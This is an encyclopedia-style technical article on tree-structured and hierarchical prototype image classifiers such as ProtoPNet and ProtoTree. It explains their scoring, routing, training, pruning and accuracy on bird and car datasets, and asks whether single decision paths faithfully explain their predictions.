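# Tree-structured and hierarchical prototype classifiers

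## Background on prototype classifiers and decision trees

Tree-structured and hierarchical prototype classifiers are neural networks that label an image by comparing it, step by step, with example patches from their training photographs. Each patch represents a learned vector called a prototype. One of the two main kinds of network is a decision tree in which each node tests for a part, such as a red chest. The other follows a taxonomy, a predefined tree of classes, and might classify a photograph first as an animal, then as a primate, then as a capuchin monkey. Both developed from a design without a tree, which compares the image with every prototype and adds up the results.

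An ordinary image network outputs a label without an explanation. Researchers can produce one afterwards, such as a heat map of the pixels that mattered, but the network doesn't use the heat map to choose the label. A prototype classifier chooses a label by comparing the image with examples, so those comparisons should show the actual reasons for its choice.

### From photograph to score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the design, without a tree, in *This Looks Like That*. They named it ProtoPNet, for prototypical part network, and presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Most later work builds on it. For their survey of the field, *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that cite ProtoPNet and kept 53 from leading venues.

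The first stage is a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters over the image. It turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 locations, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the setting. Each of these 49 vectors is a latent patch, which roughly describes what the photograph shows at that location, such as a head or a wing. A latent patch can also carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports a later prototype model whose decisions depend on information outside the regions it displays.

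A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch. ProtoPNet computes the squared distance d² between the prototype and each of the 49 latent patches, and turns it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The tiny constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of about 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, so close matches score far higher than middling ones. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. A head prototype can therefore match a head anywhere in the photograph, and the location of the highest similarity shows where the match occurred.

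Each class has ten prototypes, so 200 bird species have 2,000. A final layer computes a weighted sum of the similarities for each class, and the softmax function converts these sums into probabilities. This is flat prototype scoring, in which all the comparisons count at once, in no order.

Here is the sum with invented numbers for a photograph of a scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings. The example has only two classes, with two prototypes each. Each prototype has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

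| Prototype | Best similarity | Points for tanager | Points for cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanager's red chest | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Tanager's black wing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Cardinal's pointed crest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cardinal's black face | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 7.0 | 1.5 |

Softmax turns totals of 7.0 and 1.5 into a probability of 99.6% for the tanager.

The zeros in that table reflect a design choice by Chen and colleagues. They begin training with a weight of −0.5 between each prototype and every class other than its own, which would give totals of 6.25 and −2.0 here. A last round of training then drives most of those negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies less on arguments of the form "this is a tanager because it is not a cardinal". Later designers of trees took the opposite view of such arguments.

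A real score sheet is longer. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show a head prototype with similarity 6.499 and weight 1.180, which contributes 7.669 points. The next two prototypes add 4.950 and 4.310. The class total is 32.736, compared with 16.886 for the similar red-cockaded woodpecker. These three prototypes account for only about half of the winning score, and the rest comes from prototypes further down the sheet.

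### How a vector becomes a picture

Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by many small corrections, produces prototypes that are lists of numbers and do not correspond to any photograph. An earlier prototype network used a decoder, a second network that turns such lists back into images, but the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs.

Prototype projection removes the need for a decoder. During training, it replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from all training images of the prototype's class. The prototype then equals the vector that the network computed for a known location in a known photograph, so that part of the photograph can represent it. To crop that part, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of values.

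Overwriting a vector could change the model's predictions. To limit this risk, Chen and colleagues add a term to the training objective that pulls at least one latent patch of every training image close to a prototype of its class, so that projection moves each prototype only a short distance. They also prove that small enough moves leave a correct prediction unchanged if the winning class has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead is between 14 and 16 points, which is large given that the red-bellied woodpecker led the red-cockaded one by 15.85.

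A second term pushes the latent patches of an image away from the prototypes of other classes. This encourages each prototype to capture a feature specific to its own species and discourages prototypes for features that several species share. Tanagers and cardinals both have red chests, for example, but the two classes cannot share a red-chest prototype. Elhadri and colleagues attribute much of the redundancy in early prototype models to this fixed allotment of prototypes to each class, since some parts distinguish groups of species rather than single species. *Diverse by Design* (2026) illustrates this redundancy with a ProtoPNet that has five prototypes on background and several on the same wing pattern. Its proposed method still uses flat scoring, with 2,000 prototypes.

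### The bird photographs

Most of these models are tested on the same dataset, known as CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which were gathered from Flickr. Paid online workers drew a box around each bird and marked the positions of 15 body parts. All the birds share the same basic parts, which suits a method that compares parts, but some pairs of species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. The same species also looks very different in flight, on water or half hidden by a branch.

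TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images, which gives a model about 30 training images per species. ProtoPNet uses the species labels and, in its main experiments, crops the images with the bounding boxes. It does not use the part positions, so later researchers can use them to check whether a "wing" prototype really lands on wings.

In 2011 the dataset's makers reached 10.3% accuracy on uncropped photographs. ProtoPNet reached between 76.1% and 80.2% on cropped ones, depending on the underlying convolutional network, and was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets gave 84.8%. *Diverse by Design* reports 81.57% for a single model in 2026. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which many networks, including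 ProtoPNet's, are first trained. These networks may therefore have been trained on some of the test photographs, so comparisons between models with the same starting network are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

### Decision trees, hard and soft

A classical decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. In a tree for identifying birds, the first question, at the root, might be whether the bird has a red chest. If it doesn't, the label is black tern. If it does, the second question is whether it has black wings. A bird with black wings gets the label scarlet tanager, and one without them gets summer tanager. The two questions are internal nodes, and the three labels are leaves. The tree's depth is the largest number of decisions on the way to a leaf. Here it is two, although reaching black tern takes only one.

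In a decision tree with hard routing, each input goes down exactly one branch at every node it reaches. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, wrote that such trees are appealing because each classification depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions, each based directly on the input. Standard algorithms build a tree from the top down, choosing at each node the question that best separates the training examples by class.

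Hard branches fit badly with neural networks because gradient descent needs the output to change slightly when a parameter changes slightly. With a hard branch, the output stays the same until the branch's decision flips and the input goes to a different leaf.

Soft routing removes the jump by sending the input down both branches, each with a weight between 0 and 1. Temel (2026), in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, describes each internal node as a gate that passes on a fraction of the input it receives. Suppose the red-chest node gives "yes" a weight of 0.9 and the black-wing node gives "yes" a weight of 0.8. The leaf for scarlet tanager then has a path probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Summer tanager gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and black tern gets the remaining 0.10. In general, a leaf holds a probability for every class rather than a single label, and the tree's output is the average over all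 leaves, weighted by their path probabilities. Every weight now varies smoothly with every parameter, so the whole tree can learn at once.

Each node in Frosst and Hinton's trees applied one learned filter to the raw image, which limited accuracy. On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 reached at most 94.45%, compared with 99.21% for a convolutional network. Training the tree to imitate that network raised its accuracy to 96.76%. Prototype trees instead address the weakness by using a convolutional network to extract latent patches, which each node compares with a prototype. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) classifies prototype-based routing as a type of neural decision tree.

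### Two things called a hierarchy

Papers in this field use the word "hierarchy" for both a decision tree of part tests and a taxonomy of classes. Diagrams of the two look alike, but an internal node in the decision tree is a test, while a node in the taxonomy is a class. The training procedure uses the data to choose the test at each internal node, whereas people arrange the taxonomy before training starts.

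*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, a soft decision tree with one prototype per node. Such a tree can group classes very differently from a taxonomy. In one trained ProtoTree, the mallard, a duck whose male has a glossy green head, shares a green prototype with the ruby-throated hummingbird, because the tree tests for parts and both birds have a patch of green. A taxonomy places the mallard under ducks and ducks under waterfowl, while the hummingbird belongs to another order. If a classifier followed that taxonomy, the prototypes at its waterfowl node would have to capture what ducks, geese and swans have in common, whatever their color.

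Taxonomy networks and decision trees also differ in what they produce when stopped halfway. A taxonomy network that stops at "waterfowl" has made a usable prediction, which is either true or false. This is one reason why Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*, built HPnet, which can place an unfamiliar animal under "animal" without knowing the species. A decision tree stopped halfway has only sorted the bird into a group, such as birds with a green patch and no long bill, and no dataset label can confirm that this group is the right one.

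### What a tree promises

Nauta and colleagues argued that a tree improves on flat scoring in several ways. It orders the comparisons, so a person can follow them one at a time, as in the game *Guess Who?*. It can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. In their example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. Flat scoring makes little use of absent features because Chen and colleagues trained most of the negative weights to near zero. A tree is also smaller because different species can share a test. The tree for CUB has roughly 200 prototypes and classifies an average photograph in about eight decisions. A person could print out the whole model and read it before using it to classify anything.

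A soft tree combines all its leaves to make a prediction, but the explanation is usually a single path, which may not accurately describe how the prediction was computed. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) criticizes soft trees in general because readers have to consider several paths at once and can't interpret a leaf correctly without knowing its path probability.

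Tree depth is another concern. A tree with two branches per node needs at least eight levels to give each of 200 species its own leaf, because seven levels give only 128 leaves. Each further level can roughly double the number of nodes, and it lengthens the explanation. Under hard routing, a wrong branch taken near the root also cannot be corrected later, whereas a flat prototype classifier sums many matches, so one bad match is only one term in the total.

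A path of eight decisions in a tree has fewer steps than a flat score sheet with 2,000 comparisons, but that may not make it easier to follow. A reader can stop after the top few rows of the score sheet, but has to accept every step on the tree's path, including those where the match looks wrong. Experiments with people are needed to test which explanation they find easier to follow.

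## How a neural prototype tree classifies an image and is trained

ProtoTree (Nauta et al., CVPR 2021) starts from the same 7-by-7 grid of latent patches as ProtoPNet but replaces the weighted sum with a binary decision tree. Each internal node holds one prototype and has a right branch for photographs that contain something close to it and a left branch for those that don't. The photograph goes through the network only once, and every node compares its prototype with the same 49 latent patches.

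### What a node computes

A node measures the distance from its prototype p to each latent patch z and keeps the smallest:

d = min ‖z − p‖

The double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two vectors. The node then turns the distance into two branch weights:

right weight = exp(−d)

left weight = 1 − exp(−d)

A perfect match has a distance of 0 and sends the whole input to the right. Distances of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3 give right weights of about 0.90, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.05. Each branch gets a weight of 0.5 when the distance is ln 2 (about 0.69), so this is the dividing line between "present" and "absent".

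In the bird experiments, a latent patch is a vector of 256 numbers, and a sigmoid function keeps each number between 0 and 1. Two such vectors can be at most 16 apart. Vectors that are 0.69 apart differ by only about 0.04 in a typical coordinate, so a node sends most of the input to the right only when the match is fairly close.

The dividing line is the same at every node because a node's only adjustable parameters are those of its prototype. Earlier soft trees were more flexible. *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues, 2015) computed each branch weight by applying a sigmoid to one output of a convolutional network. Training could shape that output freely, but the node had no associated picture. In ProtoTree, the prototype and the formula exp(−d) fully define the test, given the latent patches.

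### A worked example

Each leaf holds a class distribution, meaning one probability for every class. As in other soft trees, the output is the sum of these distributions, weighted by the path probabilities:

output = Σ (path probability of leaf × class distribution of leaf)

This example uses a tree of depth 2, with invented numbers, to classify a photograph of a scarlet tanager. The root tests for a red chest and gives its right branch a weight of 0.9, which corresponds to a distance of 0.11. The root's right child tests for a black wing and gives its own right branch a weight of 0.8. The root's left child tests for a long bill, which a tanager doesn't have, and gives its right branch a weight of 0.3. The four right-hand columns show each leaf's class distribution, and the last row shows the output.

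| Path to the leaf | Path probability | Scarlet tanager | Summer tanager | Anna's hummingbird | Black tern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No red chest, long bill | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| No red chest, no long bill | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
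| Output | 1.00 | 0.7037 | 0.1817 | 0.0395 | 0.0751 |

The scarlet tanager's probability is 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.10 + 0.03 × 0.01 + 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.7037. The first leaf contributes 0.684 of this. Most of the summer tanager's probability of 0.18 comes from the second leaf, because the black-wing node sent a fifth of its input to the wrong branch.

### The tree before training

Training starts from a full tree of a fixed height h, in which every path has exactly h decisions. The tree has 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 internal nodes, each with its own prototype. For the 200 species in CUB, Nauta and colleagues trained ProtoTree with a height of 9, which gives 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. For Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 types of car, they used a height of 11, which gives 2,048 leaves and 2,047 prototypes at the start of training.

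Training determines which part each node tests and which species each leaf predicts. The prototypes start as random vectors with entries around 0.5, and every leaf starts with equal probability for every class, which is 0.5% each with 200 species.

The underlying convolutional network, or backbone, is a ResNet-50 for both datasets, a standard 50-layer network already trained on other photographs. The bird version was pretrained on iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plant and animal photographs, and the car version on ImageNet. An added layer reduces the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50 produces for each location to 256 for birds and 128 for cars.

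The backbone contains nearly all the parameters. In a tree of height 8 that classifies birds, the prototypes account for 65,280 parameters and the leaves for 51,200, out of about 24 million. The tree that a person can print and read therefore contains only about half a percent of the model's parameters. The rest, which the printout doesn't show, determine how close a given photograph comes to each prototype.

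### Learning the network and the prototypes

The algorithm trains on the photographs in mini-batches of 64. For each mini-batch, it computes the tree's outputs and the cross-entropy loss. The loss for one photograph is −ln of the probability the tree gave the correct class. The tanager's probability of 0.7037 gives a loss of 0.35, and a probability of 1 would give 0. Gradient descent then changes the prototypes and the network slightly to reduce the loss.

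In the worked example, the root's right subtree gives the scarlet tanager a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, while the left subtree gives it only 0.017. Raising the right weight at the root from 0.90 to 0.95 would therefore increase the output for the scarlet tanager from 0.704 to 0.742. This requires the distance between the red-chest prototype and the latent patch for the bird's chest to fall from 0.11 to 0.05. Gradient descent changes the prototype directly and the latent patch through the network.

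The long-bill node hardly changes in this step. Only a tenth of the input reaches it, and neither of its leaves favors scarlet tanagers, so raising its right weight by 0.05 would alter the output for that class by less than 0.0001. This node learns mainly from photographs of birds without red chests. For a black tern, the gradient at the root has the opposite sign, so the update moves the red-chest prototype and the tern's nearest patch farther apart.

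ProtoPNet's training objective needed extra terms to pull latent patches towards some prototypes and push them away from others. ProtoTree uses only the cross-entropy loss, because its routing formula already has a similar effect. A node gives its right branch a high weight only if its prototype almost coincides with one of the photograph's latent patches. A weight of 0.99, for example, requires a distance of about 0.01.

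Nauta and colleagues freeze all of the backbone except its last convolutional layer for the first 30 epochs (passes through the training images). They then train the bird backbone with a step size of 0.00001, a hundredth of the step size for the prototypes. Training takes 100 epochs for birds and 500 for cars.

The method needs only class labels, but in the bird experiments the researchers also used each training photograph's bounding box to cut four extra crops, which gave them about 30,000 training images. They left the test photographs uncropped.

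### Learning the leaves

Gradient descent could adjust the leaves too, but Nauta and colleagues found that this gave worse classification results, perhaps because optimizing everything together was too complex. They instead adjust the leaves with a separate rule that uses no gradients.

For every training photograph, whether or not the tree labels it correctly, the rule divides credit among the leaves. Each leaf's share is proportional to its contribution to the probability of the correct class. For a photograph of class k, the credit is:

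credit = path probability of leaf × leaf's probability for k / tree's output for k

In the worked example, the first leaf contributed 0.684 of the 0.7037, so it receives a credit of 0.972 for scarlet tanagers. The second leaf receives 0.026, and the other two share the remaining 0.002. The credits from each photograph thus add up to one, and all of them go to the photograph's own class. Training sums each leaf's credits by class, and the softmax function turns the totals into the leaf's new class distribution.

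Softmax exaggerates differences between totals. If a leaf's total for one species is 10 points higher than its totals for the other 199, that species gets a probability of 99.1%. Ten points is a small lead, since each species has about 150 training images after cropping. A leaf that receives little credit for any species keeps a nearly uniform distribution. This fits Nauta and colleagues' observation that most leaves end up with either a single class or almost equal probabilities for all classes.

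The leaf rule also gets training started. While all the leaves are uniform, the output doesn't depend on how the tree routes a photograph, so gradient descent doesn't move the prototypes. But the random prototypes split different species among the leaves in slightly different proportions. The first leaf update builds those differences into the leaves' distributions, and gradient descent can then enlarge them.

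The rule comes from Kontschieder and colleagues, who showed that finding the best leaves is a convex problem if the routing stays fixed, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false optimum. Their update needs no step size and lowers the loss every time until it reaches a solution. They ran it about 20 times on the whole training set before each epoch, because poor leaves strongly affect the final prediction.

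ProtoTree instead updates the leaves after every mini-batch. If an epoch has B mini-batches, each update removes 1/B of the leaf's old totals and adds the credit from the current mini-batch, so the new totals have fully replaced the old ones by the end of the epoch. This reuses outputs already computed for the gradient step, which roughly halves the training time. It also keeps the leaves up to date as the prototypes move. But the proof by Kontschieder and colleagues assumes fixed routing and covers an update that rescales the totals to add up to 1, without softmax. It therefore doesn't guarantee that ProtoTree's version lowers the loss at every step, and the evidence for using this version is the accuracy of the trained trees.

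### Pruning

A full tree of height 9 has more than twice as many leaves as there are bird species, and the class distributions of many of the extra leaves stay nearly uniform. Such a leaf adds almost the same amount to every class's score, so it has little influence on which class scores highest.

After training, Nauta and colleagues remove every leaf whose highest class probability is at most 0.01, twice the uniform value for 200 species. If this removes all the leaves below a node, they remove the whole subtree. They also remove the node above it, which no longer makes a decision because it has only one branch left, and the surviving branch takes its place.

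This removed 60.5% of the prototypes from the bird trees and 90.5% from the car trees. Average accuracy over five training runs barely changed:

| Dataset | Prototypes before pruning | Prototypes after pruning | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after pruning | Accuracy after pruning and projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 511 | 201.6 | 82.206% | 82.192% | 82.199% |
| Stanford Cars | 2,047 | 195.4 | 86.584% | 86.576% | 86.576% |

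On the 5,794 test photographs of birds, the loss from pruning amounts to less than one additional error per tree.

A binary tree with 202 internal nodes has 203 leaves, so a pruned bird tree has close to one leaf per species, and most species can be reached by only one path. This keeps the tree small, but males and females of the same species usually have to pass the same tests even when their plumage differs. ProtoPNet's ten prototypes per class can represent more of this variation.

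The PDF of a tree can be large even after pruning. M-Nauta warns in *ProtoTrees*, the guide to the published code, that the file for a finished tree can be too big for Adobe Acrobat Reader to open.

### Projection

ProtoPNet projects its prototypes every tenth epoch and then continues training, whereas ProtoTree projects its prototypes only once, after pruning. By then, its prototypes are very close to real latent patches, at an average distance of 0.0020 for birds and 0.0005 for cars.

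Moves this small can't change the tree's predictions much. If projection moves a prototype by 0.002, its distance to any latent patch changes by at most 0.002, and so does the right weight exp(−d). Over a path of nine decisions, the path probability changes by at most 0.018. The measured results are consistent with this calculation, as projection changed average accuracy by 0.007 percentage points for birds and did not change it for cars.

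A ProtoTree prototype doesn't belong to a class, so the nearest latent patch could come from any training photograph. For a node that tests for a white belly, it might come from a species classified in another part of the tree. Nauta and colleagues avoid this by searching only among species that have a leaf below the node. The picture then shows a bird that could take that branch, which should make it easier to compare with the photograph being classified. The restriction increases the average distance to the nearest patch by only about 0.00006 and leaves accuracy practically unchanged.

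The researchers make the picture by cropping the chosen training photograph around the best match, much as for ProtoPNet. In one bird tree, the green kingfisher, the hooded merganser and the red-breasted merganser share a prototype that shows a red-brown spot. One car tree identifies an Audi by its logo, and another sorts vans to one side and pickup trucks to the other. Some bird prototypes show sky or leaves instead of a bird.

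### The 2021 results

Nauta and colleagues compared the accuracies of single trees and ensembles with those that Chen and colleagues had reported for ProtoPNet. An ensemble averages the outputs of several trees trained separately on the same photographs.

| Model | CUB accuracy | CUB prototypes | Cars accuracy | Cars prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
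| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Three ProtoPNets | 84.8% | 6,000 | 91.4% | 5,880 |
| Three ProtoTrees | 86.6% | 605 | 90.3% | 586 |
| Five ProtoTrees | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |

A single ProtoTree had about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and was more accurate on both datasets, though by only half a point on cars. Three ProtoTrees combined were less accurate on cars than three ProtoPNets, and it took five ProtoTrees to match the three ProtoPNets. The best networks without prototypes in the same comparison reached 87.5% on birds and 93.8% on cars. The ensemble of five ProtoTrees came close on birds but was 2.3 points behind on cars.

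An ensemble loses some of the simplicity that a tree is meant to provide. With five trees of height 9, a reader has to follow up to 45 decisions for one bird, and the five paths may lead to different species.

### How much of the gain came from the tree

ProtoTree's 82.2% accuracy and ProtoPNet's 79.2% reflect differences beyond the classifier. ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, while ProtoPNet used a smaller ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on photographs of plants and animals prepares a network better for recognizing birds than pretraining on ImageNet's general mixture. ProtoPNet, however, had the advantage of photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, Chen and colleagues' single models, which used other backbones, reached only 72.7% to 75.7%.

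*Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) provides a fairer comparison. It reports accuracies for the original flat ProtoPNet retrained on full photographs with several backbones, including a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist:

| Classifier | Backbone | Pretraining | Accuracy on full CUB photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 72.4% |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 74.3% |
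| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 81.1% |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | 82.2% |

Replacing the backbone improved the flat model by 8.7 points. Most of this probably came from the pretraining, since the much larger ResNet-152 gained only 1.9 points over ResNet-34. When the models use the same type of backbone and pretraining, the tree's lead shrinks to 1.1 points, and ProtoTree's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The tree may have improved accuracy a little, but the lead is too small to be sure. It did match the flat model's accuracy with far fewer prototypes.

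Later tables often don't show the difference in backbones. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists both ProtoPNet's 79.2% and ProtoTree's 82.2% as ResNet-50 results, although Chen and colleagues obtained the 79.2% with ResNet-34. A reader of that table would attribute the whole three-point gap to the tree.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) retrained ProtoTree with the published code in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*. Their accuracy was 83.1% on birds, slightly above the original result, and 83.2% on cars, 3.4 points below the original. They trained for 100 epochs on both datasets, whereas the original car trees were trained for 500, which may explain the lower accuracy on cars. Xu-Darme, Varasse and colleagues (2024) reimplemented ProtoTree in *CaBRNet, An Open-Source Library For Developing And Evaluating Case-Based Reasoning Models*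 and released six trained bird trees of depths 9 and 10, which researchers can study without retraining.

Flat models have since surpassed ProtoTree's 2021 accuracy. *ProtoSolo* (2025) lists ProtoTree at 82.2% on birds and 86.6% on cars, compared with 83.6% and 88.7% for ST-ProtoPNet, a later flat model with ten prototypes per class. In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) achieved higher accuracy on birds with the original ProtoPNet design. They kept the flat score and used ProtoTree's pretrained ResNet-50, but replaced straight-line distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They also ran an automated search for good training settings, limited to 12 days of GPU time. The resulting single model reached 86.4% on full bird photographs, or 87.0% if they chose the best model by its test score, nearly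 matching the ensemble of five trees.

Willard and colleagues tuned only flat models and compared them with ProtoTree's published accuracy of 82.2%, so their results don't show that flat scoring is more accurate than a tree. ProtoTree uses straight-line distance, which did worse than cosine similarity with all six backbones they tried, so a tree might gain from the same changes.

Their results weaken the argument from size more directly. They searched for settings that improved prototype quality as well as accuracy, and rewarded models for having fewer prototypes. This produced a flat model with 86.2% accuracy and 253 prototypes, so ProtoTree's 202 is no longer a striking reduction. However, the flat model adds up all 253 similarities to score a photograph, while a single path through ProtoTree involves at most nine decisions.

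## Soft and hard routing, and when a single path explains the prediction

A path of nine decisions is short enough to read, but a soft ProtoTree's prediction draws on all its leaves. There are two sensible ways to choose a single path to explain the label. Averaging over all the leaves is a third way to get a prediction from the same trained tree.

| Reading | How it produces a label | Nodes that can affect the label |
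|---|---|---|
| All leaves | Averages the class distributions of all leaves, weighted by path probability | All |
| Most probable path | Computes every leaf's path probability and uses only the leaf with the highest | All |
| Greedy path | Takes the heavier branch at each node, starting at the root, and uses the leaf where it ends | Only those on the path |

### Why training uses every branch

Soft routing, which lets gradient descent train the whole tree at once, predates deep learning. Jordan and Jacobs used it in 1994 in their hierarchical mixtures of experts, in which a tree of soft gates divides each input among several small models. Frosst and Hinton call the leaves of their tree "bigots" because each one gives the same class distribution for every input.

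Kontschieder and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks in 2015. They treated each branch weight as the probability that an image goes left or right, and averaged the results of all paths through the tree, weighted by the probability of each path. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they replaced the classification layers of an existing network with 30 trees of depth 15. The share of images whose correct class was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 10.02% to 7.84%. However, the result would be unreadable as an explanation, because each tree has 32,767 internal nodes and each prediction therefore drew on almost a million soft decisions.

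Frosst and Hinton found that averaging over all leaves was marginally more accurate on test data, but explaining such a prediction involves the filter at every node. For a tree of depth 8, that means 255 filters instead of 8. Because they wanted an explanation, they used only the leaf with the highest path probability, and they report accuracies for this method.

Frosst and Hinton's training objective suits that choice because it penalizes individual leaves for wrong predictions more than ProtoTree's does. It computes a loss for each leaf and weights the losses by path probability, whereas ProtoTree averages the leaves' predictions and computes a single loss from the average. Suppose a photograph reaches two leaves with probability 0.5 each, and the leaves assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct class. The average is 0.5, so ProtoTree's loss is 0.69. Frosst and Hinton's loss is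 about 1.20, most of it from the second leaf.

Soft routing also takes more computation, since the number of leaves doubles with each level. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) describes a chip that forecasts low blood sugar with a soft tree and avoids the extra computation by sampling. At each node, the chip picks a branch at random, with the branch weights as the probabilities. The average over several runs approximates the soft output, and more runs make the approximation more accurate. Kontschieder and colleagues had planned something similar in 2015. A sampled path is a poor explanation, though, because two runs on the same input can end in different leaves. Sampling would also save ProtoTree little time, since comparing prototypes takes far less computation than running the backbone.

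### A case where the readings disagree

This example reuses the earlier four-leaf bird tree, simplified so that each leaf holds a single species with probability 1. The photograph shows a male Anna's hummingbird, whose rose-red throat partly resembles the red-chest prototype. The root gives its right branch a weight of 0.55. The black-wing node gives 0.6 to the right and 0.4 to the left, and the long-bill node gives 0.9 to the right and 0.1 to the left.

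| Path to the leaf | Path probability | Species at the leaf | Species after relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red chest, black wing | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 | Scarlet tanager | Scarlet tanager |
| Red chest, no black wing | 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 | Summer tanager | Scarlet tanager |
| No red chest, long bill | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 | Anna's hummingbird | Anna's hummingbird |
| No red chest, no long bill | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 | Black tern | Black tern |

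The greedy path goes right at the root, because 0.55 is more than 0.45, then right again, and ends at scarlet tanager. The most probable path ends at Anna's hummingbird. This matches the soft prediction, since the average over all leaves also favors the hummingbird, with 0.405. The greedy path went wrong at the root, where the decision was nearly even, and never reached the node where the evidence for a hummingbird was much clearer.

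A real tree might have a second leaf for scarlet tanager, for birds whose wings are out of sight. If the leaf with path probability 0.22 is relabeled this way, the routing and both single paths stay the same, but scarlet tanager now gets 0.33 + 0.22 = 0.55 in the average and overtakes the hummingbird. The greedy path then agrees with the soft prediction, and the most probable path doesn't.

Such disagreements can occur only when the probability is spread over several leaves. If one leaf has a path probability above 0.5, every branch leading to it must have a weight above 0.5, so the greedy path ends there too. All three readings are certain to give the same label if the leaf's path probability times its probability for its top species is above 0.5.

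### How often the readings of ProtoTree agree

Nauta and colleagues compared the three readings on the test photographs, using pruned trees with projected prototypes. The results are averages over five trees for each dataset:

| Reading | CUB accuracy | CUB fidelity | Cars accuracy | Cars fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leaves | 82.20% | n/a | 86.58% | n/a |
| Most probable path | 82.19% | 0.999 | 86.58% | 1.000 |
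| Greedy path | 82.07% | 0.987 | 86.43% | 0.992 |

Fidelity is the share of photographs that get the same label from a single path as from the average over all leaves. On CUB, the most probable path changes the label of about 6 of the 5,794 test photographs, and the greedy path changes about 75.

Those 75 changes lower the number of correct labels by only about eight, so many of them must replace one wrong label with another or correct a mistake. Soft routing can have been right on at most about 41 of the 75 photographs, or 55%, compared with 82% of the whole test set. The readings thus tend to disagree on photographs that the soft tree often gets wrong.

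The most probable path has near-perfect fidelity (0.999) largely because pruning leaves close to one leaf per class. If each class had exactly one leaf and each leaf held exactly one class, the soft score of a class would be the path probability of its leaf. The most probable path would then always give the same label as the average, even if the probability were spread thinly over the tree. The high fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the tree routes photographs decisively.

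The greedy path is a better test because it can go wrong in a tree with one leaf per class, as the hummingbird example showed. Its fidelity of 0.987 suggests that most photographs have a clearly preferred path. Training encourages this because, when a leaf holds a single species, the loss for a photograph of that species is lowest if every branch weight on the way to the leaf is close to 1. Kontschieder and colleagues observed this effect in their ImageNet trees. After 100 epochs, many branch weights were still intermediate, but by 1,000 epochs they had clustered near 0 and 1, so each image reached only a few leaves with substantial probability.

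Even so, fidelity measures only whether the two labels match. A photograph whose labels match counts the same whether its path has a probability of 0.99 or 0.405. If a path has eight decisions and each chosen branch has a weight of 0.9, its probability is 0.43, so more than half of the probability is on other paths. The label may well be the same, but a reader who sees only the one path would overestimate how much of the prediction it accounts for.

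The averages also come from photographs of species the tree learned, so they don't guarantee agreement on a hybrid or a badly blurred bird, for which several branch weights might be close to 0.5. A high path probability can also mislead on unusual inputs. If a photograph resembles none of the prototypes, every node gives most of the weight to its left branch, and the photograph ends up at the leftmost leaf. The path is then a list of missing parts followed by a species name, possibly with a high probability.

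### Using a hard tree or only displaying a path

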